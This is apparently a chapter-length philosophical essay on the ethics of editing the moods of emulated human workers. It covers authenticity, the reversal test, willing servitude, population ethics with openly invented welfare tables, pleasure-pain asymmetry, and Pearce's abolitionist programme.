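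The bioethicist David DeGrazia reached a similar view of authenticity in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). He argued that people are free to shape who they become, and that a change can be authentic even if it comes from a pill, so long as the person chooses it autonomously and honestly. On this view, authenticity depends more on who chose the feeling than on the feeling itself. If a lawyer saved up for her edit because she was tired of being gloomy, her new mood would count as authentic.

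The philosopher L. W. Sumner addressed both concerns in his account of well-being. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person's life goes well if she is happy with it, provided her happiness is informed and autonomous. It is informed if it would survive her learning the relevant facts, a condition not met by a wife who is happy only because she doesn't know about her husband's affairs. It is autonomous if the standards by which she judges her life are her own and not the result of manipulation. Someone whose upbringing taught her to expect nothing from life may not meet this condition.

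Suppose we told the lawyer everything, including what she earns, what her clients pay, that an engineer edited her, and that she used to play the cello. If she stayed content, her happiness would seem to be informed. But if the edit would have kept her content whatever we told her, we learn nothing from her staying content. Whether her happiness is authentic then depends mostly on Sumner's second condition, that the standards she judges her life by are her own. They probably are if she chose the edit after thinking about it, but probably not if her employer chose it to save money.

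### The reversal test

Some of the discomfort with her contentment may be status quo bias again. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a way to check for this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quality, they should give a reason to believe that the present level is the best one. Bostrom and Ord were writing about intelligence, but the test applies just as well to mood. Few people who object to raising the human hedonic set point would like to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had set it at exactly the best level.

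They proposed a second version, which we can adapt to the lawyer. Suppose a hardware fault lowers her mood by 2 points, and an engineer corrects this by raising it by 2. A year later the fault disappears on its own, leaving her 2 points more cheerful than before the fault. Should the engineer undo the correction? If the extra cheerfulness has done no harm, most people would probably leave her alone. But then it is hard to see what was wrong with being 2 points more cheerful in the first place.

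Someone could still have good reasons to keep the set point where it is. The change might be risky, or feelings might have evolved to suit our circumstances, though this second reason is weak for emulations because a virtual office is so unlike the savanna. The test is a good answer to the view that being much happier than usual is suspicious in itself, but not to Elliott's objection to feelings that no longer respond to what happens. He could say without bias that the accountant's mood should be neither higher nor lower than the accountant's life warrants.

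### Editing someone, or starting someone new

The timing of the edit makes a large difference to whether it wrongs her. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) says it is clearly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against her earlier will. He defends creating artificial people who want to serve us, but only if they have that desire from the start. In that case, the designer has not overridden an earlier person's plans or dulled her mind to make her content.

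It isn't obvious whether a new copy of the lawyer counts as a new person. In one sense she does, because she has just started running. But she remembers her childhood, her law exams and her cello, and she may well think of herself as the woman who had them. If the engineer edits the snapshot before starting her, he has changed the outlook of someone with a past, even though nobody was awake at the time. If that excused the edit, an employer could avoid blame just by switching people off before editing them.

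The employer also cannot easily argue that the lawyer has no complaint because she would otherwise not exist. This argument has some force for a being designed from scratch, because a designer who rejected one set of desires would have made someone else or nobody. But the employer could usually have made the same copy of the lawyer without the edit. The argument is stronger when wages are so low that the unedited woman would refuse to be copied, because the choice may then be between a contented copy and none.

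Bales does not think even that would settle it. He discusses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer its life to never having lived, but most of us think the couple act wrongly. Bales's explanation is that we can wrong people by creating them without one of the central goods of a flourishing life, and he considers autonomy to be one of these.

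In *Designing People to Serve*, a later chapter, Petersen questions whether the origin of a desire matters so much. He imagines that natural selection would eventually produce humans who love mathematics as we love food, and that a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order, builds an exact duplicate of one of them today. It seems odd to call the evolved person free and the duplicate unfree when the two are identical. None of us chose our basic desires, and we don't think less of a meal because evolution made us enjoy it. He suspects that people who object are thinking of brainwashing, which overrides desires that someone already has.

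Other philosophers have examples that point the opposite way. Bales borrows one from Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann works hard by nature, and Beth doesn't until the dean has her hypnotised into sharing Ann's outlook. Their minds are now alike in the relevant respects, but most of us would say that only Ann runs her own life. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, compare two conscious space probes that dive joyfully into the Sun for the sake of science. One wakes up wanting to do it, while the other grows up, goes to school and considers other lives before choosing the mission. They think only the second fully owns its decision.

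The lawyer's history contains both kinds of episode. She grew up, considered other careers and chose the law, as the second probe chose its mission. Then someone made her content to do nothing else, as the dean did with Beth. Her love of drafting may be her own while her indifference to the cello isn't. An employer might therefore avoid the problem by scanning someone who would have been content without being edited. Such a worker might be as poor and overworked as the lawyer, and feel the same.

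### May anyone create a willing servant?

Suppose that the employer does start from nothing, or edits so heavily that the result is a new person. Petersen compares the case to a retriever. People bred retrievers to enjoy fetching, and it seems kinder to throw the stick than not to. If a person loved clean laundry as much as a retriever loves a stick, he sees no clear reason why she shouldn't do yours. He admits that her life may contain only lower pleasures. But he doubts that adding a happy person with simple tastes makes the world worse, since we don't think this when a dolphin is born. (Whether adding such lives makes the world better is a question about populations, and even easily satisfied people raise it.)

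Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that a happy servant may still lack self-respect. In their example, from Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a talking cow recommends parts of its body to diners, then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. The cow is as intelligent as the diners but values its life less than their dinner, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its designers for this. They are equally troubled by Robo-Jeeves, an imaginary butler who adopts all his owner's opinions and would burn off his own legs to make his owner smile.

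Whether a spur lacks self-respect when she ends after an hour so that a client can have a routine clause by lunchtime depends on what she thinks she is giving up. If she believes another copy will carry on her life, she is giving up only an hour's memories, which is less than people can lose by drinking a bottle of wine. She is much closer to the cow if she believes she is about to die and thinks a clause is worth dying for.

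Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, clarifies the contrast with a real man, Cam, who has cleared up after students in a university cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s. Cam likes the job and has never tried for a grander one. He serves other people all day without thinking that he matters less than they do. A contented lawyer could be like Cam. Schwitzgebel concedes that his objection won't move a classical utilitarian, who would probably approve of a world full of delighted slaves.

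Bales makes the most careful case against willing servants. He concedes nearly everything defenders could ask for by imagining servants who are joyful, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. These servants want only things connected to serving. He argues that they are still not properly in charge of their lives, because they want things only because some human wants them. For example, they vacuum because someone would like a clean floor. He compares them to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses her clothes, her guests and even when to have sex according to her husband's preferences. He adds that people who design a mind this way treat it as a tool and so fail to respect its agency.

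The argument is weaker against someone who loves the task itself. Bales thinks such a worker's autonomy also suffers if her creators gave her that desire to benefit themselves, but she isn't servile in the way the wife is. He also says that a being with a wide range of desires, many of which it could lose or develop for itself, could serve humans to some extent and still be autonomous. An emulation copied from an ordinary person starts with that range. She loses it only if her employer edits out everything except work, which Scott Alexander expects employers to do.

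In another way, the argument is stronger for emulations than for the AI systems Bales has in mind. His main doubt about his conclusion is that autonomy might matter only because of something in human psychology or culture, and that he may be projecting its importance onto machines. The lawyer has a human psychology and remembers growing up in a human culture, so that doubt hardly applies to her.

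Schwitzgebel and Garza would require designers to give any mind like ours time to explore its values and perhaps change them. For a human, this takes a childhood and part of a career. An employer of emulations would have to pay for those years only once, because he could copy a worker who had already had them. A lawyer could spend five years trying other lives and, if she came back to contracts, agree to a snapshot from which all the other lawyers started. This would give each copy a much better history. But it wouldn't provide for a copy who changed her mind after a month of drafting contracts, and she would need some way to leave.

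Petersen would insist on that too. He accepts that a person designed to love laundry might reason her way out of it, and he says that forcing her to continue would be slavery. He also thinks that people can't be owned. So the best-known defence of willing servants doesn't support an employer who owns the lawyer and would delete her if she resigned. It could support an employer who lets her leave, but a worker with no savings would still need hardware to run on afterwards.

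Chomanski has argued that making such servants shows a vice, manipulativeness, but he doubts that it should be a crime, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

### Contentment and complaint

Even if the lawyer's life is good for her and nobody wronged her, she might be too content to object to unfairness. Her pay is low because millions of copies compete for the work, and someone who thinks markets are just may see no injustice in that. But if rich humans own all the hardware and could easily spare her a few hours a day, she has at least a reasonable case for objecting. Her contentment doesn't weaken that case, just as a robbery victim has still lost money even if she never misses it.

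Hughes thinks people worry too much about this. He expects that pressure from families and employers would mostly make us friendlier, more patient and less anxious, which would be good for us as well as for them. Workers already have to look cheerful, and they wouldn't have to fake it if editing let them really feel that way. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild found that flight attendants suffered from having to look happy. Those who tried to feel as happy as they looked ended up burned out, and others felt guilty about faking or lost interest in the job. In a later study, telemarketers who had to stay pleasant while customers insulted them had more lasting stress than those who could answer back.

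He also denies that happy people are pushovers. Staying calm when your boss shouts at you doesn't mean that you enjoy it. Happier people tend to be more assertive than sad ones, and friendly, outgoing people have more people to ask for help. He therefore thinks that improving someone's mood would make her better at calling the police on an abuser or organising a union.

This is a sound reply if people end up with the cheerful, energetic temperament he describes, but it is less reassuring if an employer chooses the edit. Hughes mentions a "Sisyphus drug", after a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover about making Sisyphus delighted to roll his stone uphill for ever. Such a drug would make people satisfied with their tasks without making them more confident. Hughes thinks the usual pressures favour engaged and capable people, and that democratic scrutiny can deal with the exceptions. But an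 employer who could buy either kind of contentment for the lawyer has an obvious reason to prefer the kind that wouldn't lead her to organise a union. She would have no vote unless someone gave her one, so other people would have to provide the scrutiny.

Those people would find her contentment misleading. Employers and governments often learn that something is wrong because workers strike, resign or complain. If ten thousand copies of the lawyer truthfully report that they are happy, it will be difficult to persuade anyone that they deserve an hour off. The widows near Calcutta had the same difficulty, though no one had edited them.

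Copying offers a partial remedy. Someone could keep one copy of the lawyer unedited, with the same training and memories, and let her speak for the others. She would notice the long hours and the missing cello, and she would know better than any outsider what the woman they all came from had wanted. She might get some things wrong, because she would judge the work by how it feels to her, while the others find it wonderful. But if she asked for an hour of music on their behalf, they would have no reason to turn it down, and if her employer refused, he would have to explain why.

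## What would editing change in the moral value of the whole population?

An employer who found a good edit for the contract lawyer would use it on many copies of her, perhaps ten million. The edit could affect how many copies his hardware supports as well as how they feel. People who agree about how well each copy's life is going can still disagree about whether ten million copies are better than one million.

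### Ways to value a population

Greaves writes several standard views as formulas in *Population axiology*. Let N be the number of people who ever live and w their average lifetime welfare, where a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero. The total view values a population at N × w, so an extra life worth living always improves the world if nobody else is made worse off. The average view values it at w. Critical-level views value it at N × (w − c), where c is a positive welfare level, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. Suffering-focused views put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, and on the strictest, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering.

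The total view implies that however good the lives in one population are, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, 100 lives at a welfare of 40 add up to 4,000, so 4,001 lives at a welfare of 1 would be better. Unedited emulations at subsistence look uncomfortably like the larger population.

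The alternatives also have awkward results. Suppose we could add to the hundred people at 40 either 900 people with mildly good lives, at 4, or ten people with miserable lives, at −10. The good lives would pull the average down to 7.6 and the miserable ones only to about 35, so adding the miserable lives is better on the average view. It is also better on a critical-level view with c = 5, where the 900 good lives count as a loss of 900 and the ten miserable ones as a loss of 150. Critical-level views also imply a weaker repugnant conclusion, as Parfit (2016) notes, in which enough lives just above the critical level outweigh any number of excellent ones.

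Giving up the total view may not avoid the original conclusion either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that starts by adding people whose lives are worth living and who harm nobody. It is hard to say that adding 100 people at 10 to the hundred at 40 makes the world worse. Moving all 200 to 26 is then fairer and slightly raises the average. If that is an improvement, 200 people at 26 are better than 100 at 40, and repeating the steps leads to lives barely worth living. Copying emulations isn't quite like the first step, since each new lawyer lowers the others' pay.

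### A fixed budget

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and one unit keeps one emulation at subsistence for her whole life. Without editing, the resources could support 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1 each, or 100 comfortable lives that take ten units each and have a welfare of 40 each. With editing, an engineer raises the welfare of each subsistence life to 50, but the editing uses 2% of output, so the resources support only 980 of these lives. These figures are invented, as are those for the two variations in the last rows.

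| Population | Lives | Average welfare | Total | Value at a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, at subsistence | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| Unedited, comfortable | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Edited, at subsistence | 980 | 50 | 49,000 | 44,100 |
| Edited, counting a tenth of the gain in mood | 980 | 5.9 | 5,782 | 882 |
| Edited for output, with welfare below zero | 1,050 | −2 | −2,100 | −7,350 |

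Before any editing, the hundred comfortable minds are the better population even on the total view, because ten times the resources give each of them forty times the welfare of a poor mind. It would take more than 4,000 poor minds to exceed their total welfare, and the hardware can run only 1,000.

After editing, the poor population is better on all three measures, because how a person feels no longer depends much on what she has. Normally, sharing R units of resources among more people leaves each of them worse off. If welfare is a function f of resources per head, the total welfare of N people is N × f(R/N), which may fall as N rises. If editing holds welfare at 50 for anyone who can pay for her hardware, the total is 50N, which keeps rising until everybody is at subsistence. A total utilitarian who used to want fewer, richer emulations would then have a reason to want as many poor ones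 as possible.

The repugnant conclusion still holds in theory, since 49,001 lives with a welfare of 1 would have a higher total than the 980 edited lives. But an engineer with a fixed budget no longer has to choose between more lives and better ones.

She could also edit the comfortable hundred. If 50 is the highest welfare a human brain can sustain, and the edit again costs 2% of output, she would end up with 98 comfortable people at 50. On the average view, that population would be exactly as good as the 980 poor people at 50, though on the total view the poor population would still have ten times as much value.

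### Discounting the mood, or getting the wrong edit

Many people won't accept that an edited life is worth 50. Someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship, achievement and some freedom might count only a tenth of the gain in mood. Each edited life is then worth 1 + 4.9, or 5.9. The edited population is still better on the total view, by 5,782 to 4,000, but the comfortable one is now better on the average and critical-level views.

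With these figures, the edited population is better than the comfortable one on the total view if at least 6% of the improvement in mood counts. The threshold is about 15% on the critical-level view and about 80% on the average view. A total utilitarian would therefore have to dismiss induced happiness almost completely to reject the edited population, while someone who cares about the average can reject it with fairly mild doubts about whether contentment is enough.

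In the last row of the table, an employer finds that a mild, constant dread raises output by 5%. His budget then supports 1,050 lives, each slightly worse than no life at all. All three views rank this population last, but competition would favour it because it produces the most. Copying could also quickly create a very large number of such lives. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions about conscious software, cites a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could soon far exceed the suffering that already exists.

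We can't apply suffering-focused views using the averages alone, because a life at 1 could be calm or a mixture of joy and agony. Suppose the populations divide up like this.

| Population | Pleasure per life | Suffering per life | Total suffering | Value if suffering counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unedited, at subsistence | 6 | 5 | 5,000 | −44,000 |
| 100 comfortable | 42 | 2 | 200 | 2,200 |
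| 980 edited | 50.5 | 0.5 | 490 | 44,590 |

The last column represents weak negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson (2017) describes as giving weight to both pleasure and pain but more to pain. This view strongly favours editing here. Someone who counts only suffering would prefer the comfortable hundred to the edited 980, and no emulations to either. She could be indifferent between the edited population and an empty world only if the edit removed all suffering, which is what David Pearce hopes for.

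### Counting copies

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a view on which none of these totals gives us a reason to create anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in a slogan: morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. On this view, an engineer who cheers up a lawyer already at work has done some good, but one who starts 980 cheerful copies may have done none. Taken strictly, the view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, so most philosophers soften it. On one softened version, we needn't create good lives but must avoid creating bad ones. We would then have to avoid creating the lawyers who live in dread, and could choose whether to create the contented ones.

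Short-lived copies raise a further difficulty because population theories usually assign welfare to whole lives. Suppose a lawyer has a lifetime welfare of 50, spread evenly over 2,000 equally long work sessions, and her employer runs each session as a separate copy that ends with the session. The experiences are the same and total welfare is still 50. But if every copy counts as a person, each has a lifetime welfare of only 0.025, and at a critical level of 5 their combined value is −9,950. If the copies all count as parts of one person, their combined value is 45.

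On critical-level and average views, the value of an economy of spurs could depend almost entirely on whether each spur counts as a new person. On the total view, this doesn't matter unless ending a life is bad in itself. If it is, Shulman and Bostrom point out that rapid turnover would add to the harm for each year that digital minds live.

### Minds that need very little

In the budget example, a unit of resources produces 4 units of welfare if it goes to comfortable emulations and 49 if it goes to edited ones. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Robert Nozick had called such creatures utility monsters, because utilitarianism seems to require the rest of us to give them everything we have.

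Some of the efficiency comes from needing fewer resources to sustain each mind. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Shulman and Bostrom also describe several ways each month might contain more well-being.

Hedonic skew is how much of its time a mind spends in the better part of the range of moods humans already know. Suppose an emulation feels +3 for ten hours of her day and −2 for the other six, for a total of 18. If she felt +3 for all sixteen hours, the total would be 48, though no hour would be better than her best hours now.

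Editing might extend an emulation's hedonic range to include feelings better than any that humans have. The argument for this is that an animal can lose far more in a few seconds than it can gain. If it stays in a fire for a moment, it may lose all its future offspring, whereas starving takes weeks and a single meal or mating adds only a little to its expected offspring. Natural selection would therefore have favored making the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures, but an engineer might be able to make a pleasure as strong as the worst pain. An emulation at +30 for sixteen hours a day would have a daily total of 480.

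The third route, giving minds preferences as easy to satisfy as the wish for fourteen stars, matters to people who think well-being consists of getting what we want. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about making preferences stronger. Multiplying every number in an agent's utility function by a thousand doesn't change its choices, so we can't tell from its choices alone that it wants things a thousand times as much as we do.

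Affect editing would mostly change an emulation's hedonic skew. Her hedonic range is harder to extend because her brain is a copy of a human one. Much of that brain may also be irrelevant to how well her life goes. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the large areas of cortex that process fine visual detail, and blind people are no less aware than anyone else. If efficiency were all that mattered, it would be better to use the hardware for minds built from scratch for enjoyment than for emulated lawyers edited to be cheerful. But no client would pay for those minds, so someone else would have to fund them.

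Shulman and Bostrom expect efficient minds to make it hard to share resources. If a state paid everyone the same basic income and digital minds could multiply freely, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If the state paid whoever benefited most, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human. They accept that very alien minds might have different claims from ours, but say this doesn't justify treating emulations worse, since emulations are so like us.

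They suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy with digital minds could be so rich that even 0.01% would be plenty. The split is attractive on these figures, but they don't show how a tiny minority would keep its share. The compromise would also include measures against the ultra-efficient production of misery, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

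### Is bliss as cheap as agony?

How much we should worry about such misery depends partly on how little energy it would take to produce. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagined hardware built to generate as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware built to do the same for pain. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, he introduced the names "hedonium" and "dolorium" for them. He wrote that "by symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D", where H is the number of units of pleasure per joule from the best pleasure hardware and D is the number of units of pain per joule from the best pain hardware.

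Most of us would find this surprising. Tomasik observes in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that hardly anyone would accept some minutes of torture in return for an equally long experience of any kind. Shulman explained this with the evolutionary argument about fires and meals, which applies to animals but not necessarily to every possible mind. He saw no obstacle to pleasures intense enough to make up for great pains.

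Knutsson's main reply is that we don't know what H and D measure. He asks us to compare fear and pride by counting "fearons" and "pridons" per joule, which nobody can do because nobody has said what one fearon is. One proposal is to measure a pain by the number of just noticeable differences between it and feeling nothing, but a machine could produce an enormous number of these tiny steps without suffering much. Other philosophers are more hopeful about measurement. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. That would help us compare them, but we still wouldn't know how much energy it takes to move a mind in either direction.

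Knutsson also points out that H and D are rates, not intensities. The most efficient pleasure hardware might produce a vast amount of very mild pleasure, so H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. The comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

For emulations, the difficulty of design seems the most important of these points. Christiano (2020), in *Hedonic asymmetries*, argues that animals needed stronger evolved safeguards against misplaced pleasure than against misplaced pain. An animal that finds something worse than it is will miss an opportunity, but one that finds something better than it is may pursue it endlessly and ignore real dangers. Boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasures help to prevent this. Christiano thinks these safeguards make a very good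 world difficult but not impossible to create. An emulation inherits them with the rest of her brain, whereas animals had little need for safeguards against seeking out more pain. So it may be easier to make a copied human miserable than blissful, even if hedonium and dolorium took the same resources to produce.

### What the dispute means for a suffering-focused view

Suppose someone must decide whether to apply an untested edit to the 980 lives. If it works, each has a welfare of 50, and if it goes wrong, each suffers. She compares both results with having no emulations, which counts as zero. The table gives the minimum chance of success she should require.

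| | Failure means −50 each | Failure means −500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Pain counts the same as pleasure | 50% | 91% |
| Pain counts ten times as much | 91% | 99% |

If the same hardware could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, failure would mean −500. Two people might both require a 91% chance of success, one because she cares more about pain and the other because she thinks pain takes less hardware to produce. Shulman proposes distinguishing kinds of utilitarian by the trade-offs they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson objects that their choices wouldn't reveal whether they disagreed about ethics or about engineering.

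H doesn't matter to someone who thinks happiness can never outweigh suffering. She needs to know only how likely the bad result is and how bad it could be. Magnus Vinding defends a view of this kind in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He says that even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst pain, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain. If it could, torturing some people would be right whenever it gave others enough pleasure. He adds that no one suffers from the absence of a happy person who was never created. When Shulman speaks of pains and pleasures that are satisfying on balance, Vinding asks who is satisfied, since a person in agony may insist that nothing could compensate for it.

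These arguments are strongest when one person suffers and another enjoys the benefit, which could easily happen with copies. A thousand trial copies might live through failed settings so that ten million others could be content. The arguments are less convincing within a single life, where most of us willingly accept some pain for later pleasure. Vinding also thinks it plausible that no state is better than being wholly undisturbed. If he is right, once an engineer had freed the lawyer from boredom and dread, raising her mood further would add no value.

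He also predicts that overwhelming pain may help digital minds compete, since it seems to have helped animals compete. Emulations doing office work wouldn't face physical dangers like fire, but one without savings might lose everything by missing a single hardware payment. She would then have as much at stake at one moment as an animal in a fire, and selection might favour copies who dreaded this intensely. The evidence that anxiety improves human work is weak, which counts somewhat against the prediction, but none of the workers studied faced deletion.

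### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, asked experts whether the welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one appeared. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, with one in five experts expecting a negative result.

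The optimists reasoned that people might design digital minds to be happy, that the minds could modify themselves, and that happy ones might work or sell better. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, give them monotonous tasks and optimise them for usefulness without considering how they felt. Some also worried about suffering during training.

The experts mostly doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter much so soon. Caviola and Saad defined these more narrowly than Shulman and Bostrom, as minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The experts' median estimate was that such minds would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare, and their most common answer was zero. One reason was that companies would gain little from building them. Caviola and Saad note that respondents said little against the published arguments for such minds, and may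 not have known those arguments.

These answers are only indirect evidence about emulations. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning, created by 2040. Such a system wouldn't start with human moods or a human capacity for boredom. The survey ran in February and March 2025, and 52 of the 67 participants answered the question about overall welfare. Many participants came from research groups and online communities that already take digital minds seriously, so they may have been more concerned about the subject than other experts, or better informed.

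A median of 5 also doesn't measure how much good or harm to expect, because nobody attached amounts to the points on the scale. That matters because the amounts could be very large. The same experts' median estimate was that, within ten years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans.

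## What do abolitionists hope for, and what could protect that hope?

David Pearce wants to end involuntary suffering in every creature that can feel. His manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), covers boredom and everyday disappointment as well as agony. He expects the work to take about a thousand years, and predicts that historians will be able to date the world's last unpleasant experience. Nearly everything he proposes is biological, and much of it relies on people who care about the creatures they are changing, but an emulation's employer may not care about her.

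### Drugs first, then genes

Pearce would start by relieving pain and preventing cruelty, because these are easier and more urgent than refining pleasure. He would use drugs until gene therapy is ready. His favourite precedent is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy, though most hadn't been depressed before, and Pearce reports that the effect did not wear off. He prefers drugs that work slowly, because people binge on quick rewards. He thinks crack cocaine would do far less harm if the rush came ten days after the dose.

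Gene therapy would then make good moods innate. Pearce says the brain's central reward pathway has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons. He would like to multiply them and weaken the feedback that inhibits them. He admits that some of his neuroscience is simplified to the point of parody.

In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), David Pearce compares genetic engineering with two alternatives, wireheading and better drugs. He argues that wireheading would die out because wireheads wouldn't want to raise baby wireheads. He thinks drugs will always be useful for fine adjustments but doubts that anyone wants to medicate every child from birth. Genes that raised people's baseline mood would require no regular dose, and people could keep their existing tastes.

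Pearce's most recent and more concrete programme, *A 100-Year Plan to Fix the Problem of Suffering* (2025), proposes universal access to embryo screening and genome editing. One of the genes on his list is FAAH, which is involved in Jo Cameron's unusual calm. People already alive would get gene therapy. He also wants laws closing all slaughterhouses by 2035 or 2040, and a trial of an artificial biosphere in which fertility control replaces predation and starvation. He expects the human part of the plan to pay for itself many times over because happier people are more productive, though the call-centre studies give that claim only mixed support.

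Emulations hardly figure in any of this. Pearce said in 2007 that he was sceptical about uploading people into computers. He added that uploading would do nothing for existing creatures unless the scanning destroyed them, which he called a "holocaust option".

### Would employers choose as parents do?

In a talk, BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), Pearce argues that abolition will succeed because parents will soon choose their children's genes. Over the years he had asked people where they would set a future child's temperament on a ten-point scale. Most said 8 or 9, and a surprising number said 10. He reasons that even selfish or ambitious parents would choose high, since happy children are more fun to raise and often do well in life. Billions of separate choices would then gradually produce a happier world without anyone having to organise it.

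Informal polls are weak evidence of what parents would do, and many pregnancies are unplanned. Pearce takes the second problem seriously, and replies that ordinary sexual reproduction can't last more than a few generations once medicine prevents ageing. His forecast about mood therefore depends on another bold forecast, about lifespan.

The talk also discusses cloning, which is closer to the case of emulations. Pearce expects people who clone themselves to want children without their own defects, so a depressed person would probably not choose a depressed clone. The reasoning also fits an emulation who decides on her own copies. If the contract lawyer were gloomy and a cheap edit could help, she would have good reason to cheer up a copy before starting it.

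It doesn't apply well to an employer. The lawyer's mood starts at −3, and on the invented productivity curve used earlier, raising it by m points changes her output to (100 + 4m − m²)% of its present level. If whoever chooses her mood values each extra point as much as v% of her present output, they will raise it until 4 − 2m + v = 0, which gives m = 2 + v/2.

| Value placed on one point of mood | Rise chosen | Her mood at work | Left after running costs |
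|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |
| 2% of output | 3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 6% of output | 5 | +2 | 0.00 |
| 12% of output | 8 | +5 | −2.84 |

A profit-seeking employer is in the top row, and a loving parent could easily be in the bottom one. Human parents feed and house a child for years without expecting to get the money back, so they can afford to put happiness first. A worker at subsistence has nobody to cover the missing 2.84 a day. Pearce's argument therefore depends on people who care about the mind they are creating and have money to spare.

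Copying also gives unusual choices much more influence than ordinary reproduction does. If 990 of 1,000 couples choose cheerful children and the other ten choose grimly driven ones, about 99% of the children will be cheerful. But if 990 of 1,000 scanned lawyers are cheerful and the ten grim ones are 2% more productive, employers can fill every post with copies of those ten.

Pearce doesn't rely on private choice in every case. Farmers profit from their animals, so he looks to legislation to close the slaughterhouses, and he says only a global project could end suffering in the rest of the living world. An emulation whose employer chooses her traits is closer to the farm animal than to the child. Pearce also distinguishes eugenics for the good of the individual from eugenics for the supposed good of a class, race or nation. Editing a worker to raise a company's profits is closer to the second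 kind.

Tomasik is more pessimistic than Pearce about motives. Even if minds could run entirely on gradients of bliss, he thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to build them that way. Pearce's forecast about parents requires only that people love their own children, which most do, but designers of emulations would have to care enough about strangers to lose money for their sake.

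### Minds that don't care how anything feels

If no designer cared enough to protect good feeling, the minds Gómez Emilsson calls pure replicators might take over. In *Wireheading Done Right*, he says they have an advantage over other minds because they waste nothing on making the world better.

He imagines Hanson's economy reaching a point where the most common minds do boring work 99.9999% of the time, in moods that are roughly neutral or worse, in return for a tiny holiday and the chance to multiply. If smiling takes a little attention and earns nothing, it disappears. The minds' employers may not be happy either, because they too face rivals who cut every cost.

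One objection is that natural selection has only ever produced replicators. Gómez Emilsson answers that most animals care a great deal about how they feel, because pleasure and pain evolved to motivate them. His term "pure replicator" describes what a mind cares about. A lawyer could therefore be blissful and still be a pure replicator, if she would give up the bliss without regret as soon as doing so raised her output by 1%.

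Kind people may also remove themselves from the competition. Gómez Emilsson repeats Pearce's point that when compassionate people refuse to have children to spare them suffering, any genes that incline people to such compassion will disappear from the population. Similarly, if an emulation refuses to copy herself into a miserable job, the job goes to someone who agrees to do so.

Bostrom's 2004 essay describes how an advanced economy could end up with no conscious minds in it, and so no feelings. Emulations first buy specialised software to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, and finally to make their personal decisions. Anyone who keeps a whole mind becomes like a hobbyist who knits her own cardigans, and loses business to emulations that outsource. A law about workers' moods would protect no one in such an economy, and might bring it about sooner by making conscious workers more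 expensive.

### Would there be anyone to feel better?

Pearce (2026) thinks an emulation on an ordinary computer would be unconscious from the start. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, he calls it a "micro-experiential zombie". If he is right, raising its mood would benefit nobody.

Pearce's reasoning starts from phenomenal binding. When you watch a cat, separate groups of neurons respond to its edges, colour and movement, yet you see one cat. People with a rare disorder called simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, which gives some idea of how helpless we would be without binding. In an interview (Vinding 2021, *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*), Pearce imagines that every 1 and 0 in a computer is a tiny speck of experience. The program would run exactly as before, and he sees nothing in its running, however fast or complicated, that would join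 the specks into someone who sees a cat. Vinding adds that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could exchange the same signals as a computer's parts, and that it would be strange to think the lighthouses shared a mind.

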